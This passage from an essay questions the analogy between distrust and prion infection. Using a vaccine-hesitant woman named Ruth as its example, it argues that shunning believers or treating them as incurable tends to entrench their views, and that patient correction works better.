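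People who think of distrust as a prion may want to drop distrustful people as friends or keep them out of groups. The parents who paid to have young Moonies seized and deprogrammed went further, because they believed their children could no longer choose for themselves. Sabien is much gentler, but he argues that the most trusting groups can't do their best work while rehabilitating people who would damage that trust.

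He has a point about behaviour, since one free rider can lower a whole group's contributions. A reading group doesn't need a theory of infection to ask a man to leave for shouting at the others. Excluding someone for what she believes is harder to justify. Ruth may be a considerate friend who never mentions vaccines.

Excluding believers can also help their beliefs last. If ten groups each expel one opponent of the vaccine, those ten people may form a close group and confirm one another's views. Exclusion also cuts believers off from people who could help, such as a nurse whom Ruth would trust over the health agency. The students who helped Derek Black leave white nationalism were the ones who kept talking.

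The analogy also makes it hard to separate a claim from the person who holds it, because in prion disease the infected molecule is also the infectious one. But people can act against a claim and leave the believer alone. An editor can stop repeating a false story about the vaccine without anyone avoiding Ruth. Not repeating the story may be worthwhile, since hearing a falsehood again can undo a correction. It also has drawbacks. Smith worries about the common wish to suppress an idea for the safety of one's own tribe, and a group that tells its members that outsiders censor the truth will welcome any real example of censorship.

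Fatalism may do as much harm as quarantine. A doctor who knows a disease is incurable will reasonably stop trying to cure it and make the patient comfortable. A family that thinks of Ruth this way may stop answering her questions, although she has not yet heard a good answer to the one that worries her most. The research on recovery gives them reason to keep trying, with modest expectations. They could find out what convinced her, answer that, and return to it a month later, because the effects of many corrections fade. They could also ask the midwife whether she still believes what she told Ruth. The health agency could publish its records of vaccine injuries, including the embarrassing ones, so that Ruth can check them.
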